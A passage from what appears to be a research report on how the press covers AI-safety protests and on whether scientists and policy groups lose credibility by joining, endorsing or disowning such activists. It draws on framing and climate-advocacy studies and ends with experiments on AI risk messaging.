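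The paradigm also has exceptions. The Communication Initiative summarises a study that did not find the expected overall bias towards the authorities in protest coverage. In that study, reporters explored the underlying issues less when a protest involved confrontation. Protests about issues already in the news got more attention, but reporters did not necessarily look more deeply into the protesters' reasons. The danger from AI was prominent in the news by autumn 2026, so AI protests may attract more reports without much more explanation of the protesters' reasons.

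### Attention without the message

Just Stop Oil became famous, but most people didn't learn what it wanted. Berglund and colleagues analysed British press articles that mentioned the group between March 2022 and March 2025. In the news database they used, the most common subject category for these articles was civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. More than 2,000 articles were filed under sport because activists had interrupted sporting events, and almost as many were filed under tennis as under climate change.

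Only about 14 per cent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of Just Stop Oil's demand. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people (7 per cent) could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample was not nationally representative, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Reporters explained Just Stop Oil's demand less often as the group became better known. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, only two of 34 did, although the Guardian is a left-leaning paper that sometimes published the group's supporters. Berglund and colleagues also checked whom reporters quoted in 60 randomly selected articles from across the press. Between the same two months, the share that quoted activists roughly halved, while more articles quoted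 members of the public and affected businesses, who were overwhelmingly negative. Reporters may therefore explain a new group's demands for only a short time, and most AI groups are young enough to be in that period.

Law-breaking only partly explains the hostility. The Daily Mail, a right-leaning paper, used the word "eco-zealot" in about a third of its articles on Just Stop Oil. But when people sawed down the cameras that enforce a London charge on polluting vehicles, the paper called them activists or vigilantes, and described one as a "masked maverick". Berglund and colleagues conclude that the paper objected to climate protest more than to disruption. Similarly, a paper that wants AI companies to move faster might mock AI protesters however politely they behave.

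The attention may still have helped the cause. Articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The protests may have put licences in the news, much as Wasow argues that civil rights protests influenced headlines in the 1960s. But the two main political parties were also arguing about licences that summer, which would have produced many articles anyway.

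Lawful protest may get more positive coverage but much less of it. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, yet British papers mentioned Just Stop Oil more often that month. Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar (2024), in *The power of protest in the media*, suggest that advocates should choose a strategy based on whether they want attention for an issue or positive coverage.

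### How framing affects audiences

Hostile reporters might be repeating what their audience already thinks, so researchers test whether coverage changes opinions by showing people different accounts of the same kind of protest.

*Framing effects of television news coverage of social protest* (McLeod and Detenber, 1999) compared three versions of a television story about an anarchist protest, which differed in how strongly they supported the status quo. A story can support the status quo by, for example, relying on officials and leaving out the protesters' views. Viewers of stories that supported the status quo more strongly were more critical of the protesters, identified with them less and criticised the police less. They were also less supportive of the protesters' right to express themselves, and thought the protest less effective, less newsworthy and less popular with the public.

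The effect on perceived popularity could matter to AI groups. Someone who thinks hardly anyone takes a warning seriously may hesitate to take it seriously herself, even if the reporter never disputes it.

The effects were probably modest. *Effects of Mass Media Framing of Protest Movements* (Teresa, 2022) lists 212 participants and a correlation of 0.13 for this experiment, or roughly a Cohen's d of 0.27. That is about twice the gain for moderates that Simpson and colleagues found, though it combines several outcomes.

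Teresa also pools 37 results from 29 studies and reports an average correlation of 0.35. This does not mean that framing usually changes readers' opinions by that much, because 31 of the results came from analyses of news and other texts, which cannot show how readers reacted. The results also ranged from −0.61 to 0.90, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular report.

In *Protest Coverage Matters*, Brown and Mourão (2021) varied the framing and images in articles about black civil rights protest. Participants supported and identified with the protesters more when the article presented the protest as part of a debate than when it presented a riot or a confrontation. But most of their reactions depended more on their earlier support for the movement than on the framing.

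News framing could have more effect on people's views of lesser-known groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI, unless people rely on their existing opinions of technology companies and of activists in general.

Outside experiments, it is also hard to tell whether coverage changed people's opinions or their opinions affected what they watched. In Young's survey of Americans about Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest camp against inequality and corporate influence, people who watched more network news tended to view the protesters more favourably. This is the opposite of what one would expect if such coverage discredits protest, but people who liked the movement may have followed the news about it more closely.

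These studies are mainly about how audiences see protesters, police and movements, and do not show whether framing changes belief in a danger.

### Coding a report

To code a report is to record its features by fixed rules, so that different people can compare different reports. Five questions cover most of what matters for an AI protest:

1. *Label:* what does the headline call the protesters? "Doomer" invites ridicule, "activist" is fairly neutral, and "former AI researcher" gives readers a reason to listen.
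2. *Demand:* could someone who had read only this report say what the protesters want?
3. *Expert:* does the reporter quote anyone on the danger who knows the subject and belongs to neither the protest group nor the company?
4. *Appearance and arrests:* how much space goes to clothes, props, bodies, disorder and the police?
5. *Company:* does the company reply, or does the reporter at least mention that it has not?

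McLeod sees asking the company they are protesting against for a reply as a way of taking protesters seriously, because the reporter has to put their complaint to the people they accuse. He would make room for the reply by leaving out bystanders, who often know little about the issue.

In a proper study, two people would code the same reports separately and compare their answers. Young and an assistant did this for 25 of the 103 stories about Occupy Wall Street in her study. They agreed completely on whether a story mentioned violence by protesters, but Young dropped three other items because they agreed too little on them, including whether the journalist openly endorsed the movement.

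Counting features can also mislead. The satirical programmes in Young's study repeated many of the usual criticisms of protesters but supported the protesters overall. Coders should therefore also record a report's overall tone.

### Six reports compared

The table applies the questions to six reports published between September 2025 and November 2026. These are only examples and cannot show how the press as a whole treats AI protesters. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* is a sympathetic magazine feature that begins with a PauseAI volunteer. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, attacks a march in San Francisco. The entries for these two articles cover only the headline and opening, which is all that many readers read.

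| Report and tone | Label | Demand | Outside voices on the danger | Appearance, arrests and disorder | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The San Francisco Standard, September 2025 hunger strikes; neutral | "Hunger strikers" | Full list near the end; the headline overstates it | Geoffrey Hinton and the 2023 extinction statement | Diet and a fainting episode | Reported as silent |
| Morgan, February 2026 feature on Stop AI and the 2025 hunger strikes; fairly sympathetic | "Resistance" | Stated | Hinton, Stuart Russell and a researcher leaving Anthropic | A striker who seemed "almost frail"; a long passage on Sam Kirchner | Reported as silent |
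| Eastman, September 2026 march; hostile | "Manufactured AI Panic" | Vague: "an emergency response" | None in the opening | T-shirts and robots in the headline | No reply in the opening |
| Formosa Deportiva, October 2026 feature on Pull the Plug and PauseAI; fairly sympathetic | "Plotters" and "activists" in the text | PauseAI's only in outline; Pull the Plug's missing | Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic | Four of 25 paragraphs on crime and violence | No reply from Nvidia; Anthropic's warning to investors quoted |
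| Huck, October 2026 feature; sympathetic | "People fighting back" | Stated | Coxon's warning | A volunteer who often cries; a photograph of a prop | No reply in the opening |
| TechSpot, November 2026 hunger strike; neutral | "Activist" | In the headline, with all conditions listed | Anthropic's own warning to investors | Length of the fast | Anthropic's published statements cited |

The San Francisco Standard's headline described hunger strikers as "calling for an end to AI", which was much more than Michaël Trazzi's conditional demand. The article lists Guido Reichstadter's three demands in its third-to-last paragraph. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought both men more extreme than they were.

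TechSpot, by contrast, used its headline for Elliot Callender's most practical demand, a product warning that "AI might kill everyone". The demand probably suited a headline because it is short, surprising and understandable without background. One headline is weak evidence, but it fits McLeod's advice that protesters should state clear, concise and reasonable goals.

The feature in Formosa Deportiva describes Pull the Plug's interruption of a dinner in detail but never mentions the citizens' assemblies the group wants. It also calls a member's intervention at a conference an "impassioned speech" in one paragraph and an "outburst" in the next.

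Quoting official sources may harm AI protesters less than the protest paradigm predicts. Officials usually contradict protesters or play down their complaint, but a reporter who quotes Anthropic's warning to investors makes a protester outside the company's office look less eccentric. The warning supports the protesters' fear more than their demand, because the company can still argue that the danger is a reason for careful developers to continue.

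### Whether scientists appear in the story

Reporters can show that activists are not alone by mentioning scientists who share their concern. The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter and a supporter had cited Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and that many researchers had signed the 2023 statement. Morgan quoted Russell's comparison of AI development to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, and added that experts disagree about what the risk is and how likely it is.

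These reports cite statements that Hinton and Russell made elsewhere, and neither comments on the protesters. A reader may assume that Hinton supports a hunger strike when he has only said that he fears the technology. Reporters could avoid this by asking scientists about the danger and the protest separately.

Eastman opens her article by treating the demonstrators as representative of everyone who worries about AI. She attributes the warnings of rogue agents and human extinction only to them, under a headline that calls the panic manufactured. A reader who knew nothing else would not guess that the heads of the companies the marchers were confronting had voiced the same fear.

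A sympathetic profile can also leave activists to represent everyone who is worried about AI risk. Huck's profile begins with Laiba Rehman, who paused her astrophysics studies to try to prevent human extinction, which she thinks could come within two years. She cries about it a few times a week. Readers will probably believe she is sincere and may well like her. But the article gives her forecast before it mentions anyone who has worked on advanced AI, and a sceptic could attribute her fear to temperament.

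Some activists are also experts, so coders should record expertise and independence separately. The feature carried by Formosa Deportiva quotes Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer who runs PauseAI, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run its British branch. Their training gives readers a reason to listen, but they are not independent of the campaign. The feature quotes only one outside academic, who discusses political violence rather than the danger from AI.

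Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of AI protest coverage, so it is unclear how often reporters mention scientists or let activists speak for everyone who warns about AI risk. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker) examines who gets a voice in AI news generally. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that ended in September 2023, only four months after PauseAI began.

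*From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (2025) uses 6,632 articles to compare how 21 German news sources with different political leanings covered disruptive and conventional climate protests. Researchers could compare coverage of Stop AI's blockades and PauseAI's marches in the same way, though they would have far fewer articles.

### Activists' own clips

Activists who post their own videos choose the caption, the camera angle and where the clip ends, so any lack of explanation is their own doing. Researchers therefore need to code these clips separately from news reports. Young cites a study of the 2011 Egyptian protests in which New York Times coverage followed the protest paradigm more closely than posts on Twitter or a citizen blog did. Posting directly may help protesters avoid some of the usual distortions of news coverage.

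But activists don't always use this freedom to explain their case. Pull the Plug captioned its film of the Nvidia dinner "activist disrupts elite AI network dinner – Nvidia edition", leading with the disruption as a hostile reporter might have. The protesters gave one reason at the dinner, that they had not consented to the companies' plans, but the caption left it out.

The group's conference clip contained more of an argument, which was that the men in charge of AI were incompetent or worse. That accusation takes a few seconds to make, but explaining why an AI system might resist being shut down takes longer, so short clips may spread more distrust of executives than understanding of the risk.

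News reports also use activists' own material. The San Francisco Standard quoted posts by Reichstadter and Trazzi on X, which let both men give their reasons in their own words. Huck's photographs carry a joint credit to PauseAI UK, and one shows protesters with a "Wheel of P(doom)". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the wheel's outcomes include "Everyone Dies" and "We're OK". The protesters brought the wheel themselves, though a coder might take the picture as a sign that the press looks for odd props. PauseAI advises its members to be careful not to look crazy.

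Activists lose control of a clip once other people share it. A critic could repost the conference speech with a mocking caption. A coder should therefore compare the original with the most widely shared copies and note whether each version shows the activists saying what they want and why. Pull the Plug could also show its clips to people who have never heard of it and ask them what the group wants, since few people could answer that question about Just Stop Oil.

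## Whether experts and moderate groups should stand with activists

A researcher who shares activists' fear of AI can join them, endorse their aim but not their tactics, stay silent, or publicly disown them. A policy group has the same four choices, but its decision also commits staff and donors who may disagree. Most of the evidence on the downsides of these choices comes from climate science, where researchers have argued for years about whether they can campaign and still be trusted.

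### Scientists who argue for policies

The best-known experiment, by John Kotcher and colleagues, tested how advocacy, or arguing in public for action or a policy, affects scientists' credibility. In the summer of 2014, they had more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* When the study appeared in 2017, ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that five of the six advocacy statements did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants.

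PsyPost took this to mean that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific policy but not when he speaks in general terms. However, another of Wilson's posts called for equally specific limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants, and it did not hurt his credibility. What people think of the policy probably matters more than how specific it is. A later review, summarised in Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*, also found that the loss of credibility from backing a specific climate policy depends on the policy's popularity. An AI researcher may therefore risk little by calling for independent safety tests and much more by calling for the destruction of existing models.

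Advocacy can even raise an expert's credibility. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 996 Dutch adults who read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. An invented professor gave only the facts in one version and told readers to get rid of their tiles in the other. Readers of the second version rated him as more credible, especially for his care for society, but were no more likely to feel called to act.

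The researchers chose gardens because the subject is fairly uncontroversial, so the result may not extend to AI. The professor in the second version also mentioned that he had removed his own tiles. His example may have persuaded readers more than his advice did, as happened with the solar panel organisers in Connecticut.

Experts seem to gain less credibility from advocating regulation than from advocating voluntary change. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns. The gain disappeared when the scientists recommended regulations and mandates, which most AI policy groups want.

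Kotcher's study tested reactions to a Facebook post, which is very different from a march. In a commentary on the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say or do anything in public, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

### Scientists who march or get arrested

*Actions speak louder than words* cites a large survey in which 23 per cent of scientists said they had joined legal climate protests and 10 per cent said they had taken part in civil disobedience.

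*Out of the labs and into the streets* tested how a scientist's support for a protest affects public trust. In October 2024, the study had 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, while in others an environmental scientist, Alex Fraser, endorsed or joined the protest.

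Participants trusted Fraser about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it, though the evidence for this was weak. The evidence that his conduct made no difference to their trust in environmental scientists generally was much stronger. His involvement also did not increase opposition to drilling, support for the activists or donations to climate groups. Only 29 per cent of those who read about him mentioned his part in the protest when they summarised the article, so many may hardly have noticed him.

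That experiment did not include a comparison in which Fraser was a scientist with no connection to a protest. Thürmer and colleagues added this comparison in two American experiments. Each participant read about two environmental scientists and rated both.

The first experiment, with 491 participants, compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews and public talks about research. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent (5.44 compared with 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally. The second experiment, with 636 participants, compared a scientist who taught and did research with one who had been arrested for trying to block freight trains.

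| Average rating in the second experiment | Teaching and research only | Arrested at a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| Credibility of the findings (0 to 10) | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| Hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 1.75 | 2.49 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.13 |
| Participants' own intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.99 | 6.31 |

The loss of credibility (d = 0.54) was several times larger than the gain in support that moderates got from radicals in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. It was largest among the people campaigners most need to persuade. Participants who did not consider themselves activists marked down the arrested scientist's findings by 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 points among those who did. The loss was also greater among people on the right and people with little trust in science. The average participant still found the arrested scientist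 fairly credible.

The hypocrisy ratings are surprising, because if people respect those who act on their warnings, they should think a scientist who goes to jail over the climate *less* hypocritical than one who lectures about it. Participants also thought the arrested scientist cared slightly less about the environment, which is hard to explain as a considered judgement. They may have disliked the conduct and therefore rated the scientist worse on everything. An AI expert who hopes that an arrest will prove her sincerity should take this possibility seriously.

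The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Thürmer and colleagues took their description of the arrested scientist from an earlier experiment by Friedman, which had found no loss of credibility, and their participants rated the scientist about as highly as Friedman's had. Thürmer and colleagues found a loss because they also asked about a scientist who did not protest at all. The studies suggest that most of the loss in credibility comes from having any public tie to a protest, and that someone who has already endorsed one may lose little more by attending.

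The loss of credibility may be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants rated the two scientists one after the other, which invites comparison, whereas a newspaper reader usually encounters only one. In the first experiment, the activist scientist also said they saw no strong divide between research and activism, while the other claimed to be a "neutral expert". Participants may have been reacting to those remarks more than to the rallies.

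The rise in perceived risk that Friedman found was about a third of a standard deviation, among students who had read about a little-known effect of climate change. A protesting expert might therefore make a danger seem more serious while making her own findings seem less reliable. But the students were mostly left-leaning, and nobody has shown the same effect in the general public.

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the international research. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the review found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens scientists' credibility, and any effects tend to be modest. Two of the reviewers also ran the experiment about Fraser, so the review is not a fully independent check on it.

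None of this research concerned AI. Climate scientists broadly agree about the danger of climate change, so one who protests can claim to speak for the field. AI researchers don't broadly agree about the danger of extinction, and an audience that knows this might be quicker to attribute a researcher's protest to her temperament.

### What each choice does

The table applies this evidence to the four choices. Most entries are judgements, because researchers have tested joining and endorsing but not staying silent or disowning.

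| Choice | Speaker's credibility | Activists' standing | Public's ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Small loss at a lawful march, larger at a blockade | Probably little change | Worse, unless the speaker explains the differences |
| Endorse the aim but not the tactic | Probably a small loss at most | Mixed: support for the demand, criticism of the conduct | Better, if the audience hears both halves |
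| Stay silent | Safe until someone links the speaker to the activists | No direct effect | Depends on reporters and opponents |
| Publicly disown | Probably safest with officials; may look disloyal to supporters | Worse | Best |

A scientist who joins a protest also affects colleagues who had no say in the decision. In the second experiment, trust in the arrested scientist's whole field fell by 0.4 points, so an AI researcher who plans to join a sit-in has some reason to warn her colleagues first.

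Experts can also change the protest they join, sometimes for the worse. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, praises the November rally at Anthropic's stock-market listing for its energy and single message, but thinks it was far too friendly to the company. Some signs had jokes only AI researchers would understand, and one reproached Anthropic for breaking its word. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to say that only recursive self-improvement should stop. Tadepalli argues that a reporter would see a family squabble. He does not show that any reporter did, and officials may have found the correction reassuring. Even so, an expert's careful qualifications can conflict with what an angry crowd wants from a speech.

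Most moderates would like to endorse the activists' aim but not their tactic, and this is the position others most easily misreport. Stuart Russell came close to it in San Francisco when he testified at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial. He could explain the danger from AI under oath, and at greater length than in a news clip, without chaining a door or recommending that anyone else do so.

The experiment about Fraser is a small reason for caution. Participants thought the protest was slightly more radical when he endorsed it from a distance than in the other versions. But he endorsed the protest itself, not just its aim, so the result is only loosely relevant.

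*Staying silent* has a principled defence. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) argues that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in rare cases where science gains more than it loses in public trust. This advice is hard to follow for someone who thinks her own field may kill everyone, because people also draw conclusions from silence. In reporting on Elliot Callender's hunger strike, Pho observes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. People who notice that gap may conclude that the experts are not really worried.

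Publicly disowning activists should sharpen the contrast between them and moderate groups, but it also makes it easy for a hostile reporter to write that even people who fear AI think the protesters are wrong. Disowning works best when it is specific. PauseAI's chief executive criticises gluing oneself to roads and gives his reasons, which is easier to defend than calling another group crazy.

### The argument within AI safety

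People who worry about AI disagree about protest partly because they expect different things from officials, companies and the public. Research could settle some of these disagreements, but others are about values or temperament.

#### Association

Anton Leicht fears that the public will associate serious organisations with cranks. Other critics, who share PauseAI's goal and like its members, object even to its lawful protests. They argue that people now see activists as dishonest and destructive, and that PauseAI borrows activists' slogans and style, but not their bad conduct. On this view, donations to PauseAI make the public trust AI safety arguments less.

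Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replies that animal advocates seldom worry about guilt by association. The Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute welcomes Tyson's investment in alternatives to slaughtered meat, and neither group seems to be hurt by the other's approach. She grants that one member's conduct may have hurt everyone's reputation when AI risk was a fringe idea, but thinks the danger shrinks as more people form their own opinions about it.

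Each side of this empirical dispute has some evidence. Experiments on radical flanks support Elmore, since moderates' popularity stayed about the same or rose slightly beside radicals. The experiments by Thürmer and colleagues support the critics, but only for experts who take part themselves. Elmore's example also involves two organisations with distinct names and very different work, unlike PauseAI and Stop AI.

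#### Capture

Leicht also wrote in his newsletter that a popular movement would probably be "captured by reductive overtones" and would muddy the policy debate with misguided proposals, Transformer reports. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any alliance between AI safety and broader anti-AI groups. For example, he says the two sides cannot agree on the facts about data centres' water use.

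Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks technical and policy experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She thinks the climate movement stays united despite its many disagreements because everyone in it wants to slow and reverse global heating. She is less sure that people worried about extinction, copyright or jobs could agree on one goal, but suggests that regular meetings might help.

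One can check for capture by tracking how a group's demands change as its membership broadens. So far the record is mixed. Stop AI has moved from talking only about extinction towards jobs and surveillance, as Leicht would predict. Stop the AI Race attracted marchers with complaints about rents and layoffs in July 2026, but by November it wanted a treaty to ban superintelligence, which is closer to the worry about extinction than its original demand.

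#### Polarisation

If one political party adopts the warning about AI, supporters of the other may reject it. Rogers considers this the more reasonable argument for keeping the public out. De Simone says his movement must avoid such a partisan split "at all costs", and Elmore has called it the biggest downside of advocacy. She once imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "pause AI" and his opponents then refusing to use the phrase. But she believes AI will become a partisan issue whatever activists do, and that a broad coalition offers some protection.

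She has a point that AI will inevitably become an election issue, even if moderates stay away from protests. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

The evidence is mixed on whether scientists' protests polarise people. Thürmer and colleagues cite surveys taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, a set of American rallies. Liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' got worse. The experiment about Fraser found no such split. An expert's party politics may damage her credibility more than protesting does, since the University of Bath's *Risks of Academics’ Political Engagement on Social Media* reports that scientists lost credibility as their views became more explicitly left-wing or right-wing. An AI researcher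 who shares a stage with speakers attacking one party therefore has reason to worry about their speeches as well as her own.

#### Fragile gains

The best argument for protest is that the gains from quiet work have not lasted. Transformer credits insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Trump rescinded the order. By late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act, and the delay has since become law. Campaigners also point to SB 1047 as evidence that modest demands can fail. AI companies fought the bill, a fairly mild Californian measure on the safety of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

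These cases show that moderates lose, but not that they would have won with a mass movement behind them. Mass movements also have their victories reversed. California also passed a narrower transparency law the year after the veto, which suggests that the quiet approach still works sometimes.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from British abolitionism, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. It is a good example of insiders and campaigners working together, because its leaders lobbied Parliament while popular support grew. But abolition took decades. The abolitionists' committee formed in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. Someone who expects catastrophe within a few years would need AI protest to work much faster.

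The effect of combining expert and moderate advocacy with protest is an empirical question, but it is very hard to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same law without the protesters.

#### Access and clear thinking

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defends moderate work partly because of its effect on the person doing it. He finds the details of each AI company's situation more interesting as a moderate, and says radicals often treat the companies as faceless villains. Someone trying to persuade well-informed engineers has to know how their employer works, and the engineers will correct her when she gets something wrong.

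PauseAI volunteers dispute his description of them. In one campaign, they accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific promises about testing, and the organisers considered how the company's staff would react. But a volunteer who used to work in machine learning concedes that he struggles to have real conversations with people at the leading companies, and sees this as a drawback of activism.

Being moderate also has drawbacks. Elmore warns that people who depend on AI companies for salaries or access may adopt the companies' view of what is reasonable. She also thinks that working for an AI company confuses the public, because most people would not expect someone who considers a technology deadly to help build it. De Simone complains that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as the "good guys" when all of them are in the same race.

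An expert who marches could easily check how much access she lost, by comparing her invitations from companies before and after. The choice also depends partly on temperament. People who enjoy technical argument and dislike crowds will probably do more good in a meeting room, and others at a protest.

#### Honesty

Some people refuse to stand with PauseAI because they think it exaggerates certain risks on its website. Defenders reply that research on protest has found little evidence that such minor faults cause a backlash. That may be right, but it does not answer the objection. Someone who thinks a claim is false has a reason not to be associated with it even if nobody would notice, and no experiment could show otherwise.

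### An academic invited to speak at a lawful march

Suppose PauseAI invites a professor of computer science to speak at a march past the offices of several AI companies. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent, supports compulsory testing and a pause that all countries observe, and advises a few legislators' offices. She has never been to a demonstration.

Going to rallies would probably do little harm to her standing with the public. In the experiment closest to her situation, it lowered a scientist's perceived competence by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale and did not reduce agreement with the message. The legislators' staff matter more, because they may value her for being neutral. She can ask them whether they would stop calling her. If two of the offices say they would, that is better evidence than any experiment on climate scientists.

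An expert who speaks at a protest is unlikely to convert many people. The marchers already agree with her, and Fraser's presence did not help the protest he joined. The main benefit is that she can explain to reporters why an AI system might be dangerous. Without her, they may cover the costumes and arrests instead. She gives up some independence by speaking, but she does not become a member of the group.

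Before she accepts, she should find out:

- exactly what the march will demand, and whether she supports it;
- who else will speak, and whether any of them will attack a political party;
- whether anyone plans to block a door that day;
- whether she may say where she disagrees with the organisers.

A blockade on the same day could overshadow her speech, as the sit-in at Anthropic's listing may have overshadowed the former researchers.

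Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists who protest can present themselves as private citizens. That will not work well here, since PauseAI invited her because she is a professor. She can instead separate the two roles within the speech. She can first explain what researchers know and where they disagree, then give her own estimate, and finally say that her support for a pause is a political judgement on which other experts differ. She does not need to exaggerate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to please the crowd, because that figure is already alarming.

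On these facts she should accept. She should decline if she is serving on an official inquiry, if the organisers will not rule out a blockade, or if she would be embarrassed to defend the demand to a colleague. If she declines, she could offer to brief reporters on the morning of the march, giving them the same explanation of the danger while staying independent.

### A policy group asked to comment on a blockade

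Suppose Stop AI members have chained the doors of an AI company, and nobody is hurt. A reporter with an hour until deadline calls a policy group that drafts testing rules. The story's headline will probably mention "AI safety activists".

Silence is a poor choice once a reporter has called, because the story could leave officials and journalists unsure whether the group approves of the protesters' conduct, and its reputation depends mostly on them. Full condemnation would make the group's position clear, but it would use the group's one quotation on that conduct and tell readers nothing about testing. The group also shares Stop AI's fear, so pretending otherwise would be dishonest.

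When reporters ask a moderate group about a disruptive protest, the best answer rejects the tactic and states the group's own aim. Reporters often quote only one sentence, so the answer should put both points in a single sentence that can't be split by accident, such as "We don't block doors, but the danger is serious enough that the law should require independent tests of advanced AI."

Before calling the reporter back, the group should check whether it shares a funder or staff member with Stop AI and whether anyone made threats or caused injuries. If it does share a funder or staff member, it must not deny a connection, because the reporter may find out and the denial would then become the story. If there were threats or injuries, it should condemn them without any "but", as the protest groups did after the April attack. It should also describe the blockade accurately, because falsely calling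 a peaceful sit-in violent would help anyone who wants to treat all critics of AI as dangerous.

If no reporter had called, the group would usually do better to say nothing, because a press release could tie it to a story that did not mention it. PauseAI, however, gains more from speaking first, because people can easily confuse it with Stop AI, and it can point to its written ban on law-breaking.

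## Testing the effect of AI activism on credibility

No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to AI protesters who march with how they respond to those who block doors or fast. The closest evidence comes from experiments testing which warnings about AI persuade people or move them to act. Nearly all of these vary the message and leave protesters out.

### Experiments on AI messages

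In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that human extinction scored lowest on an index of willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harms to relationships 38. The index probably rates each harm relative to the strongest, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so 14 does not mean that only 14 per cent of readers would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

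*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) also found that messages about extinction did worst. The survey asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last or second to last of six themes in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

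This method can only rank messages against one another, so a message that moves most people will still come last if all the others move them more. People may also misjudge what would move them. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the researcher Shreedhar says people asked for gentle, polite climate messages, but urgent ones worked better in a test on 350,000 people.

Willingness to act is also different from belief. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) came closer to measuring belief, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or no headlines. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe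 by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

Critics of extinction warnings say they distract people from the harm AI already does. In the May experiment, catastrophe headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, though the evidence was borderline after the researchers allowed for the number of tests. The larger June experiment found no such drop. Experts who warn of extinction therefore have little reason to fear that people will stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs.

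An extinction warning may thus persuade people without moving them to act. Such a message could work well for a policy institute that needs to be believed, even if an organiser couldn't use it to recruit.

None of these results shows how people respond when the warning comes from a disruptive protester. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so participants read warnings that sounded like a respected newspaper. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including one by Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The texts differed in argument as well as author, so a stronger reaction to Russell's could be due to his reasoning or his reputation. Another 2025 experiment varied the messenger, but it compared a scientist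 with a journalist and concerned AI's effect on the environment.

### Rival explanations for the turn towards pacing

PauseAI had been asking for a halt for more than three years when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI staff. Activists could claim some credit, but asking early is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone, since a great deal else happened in those three years.

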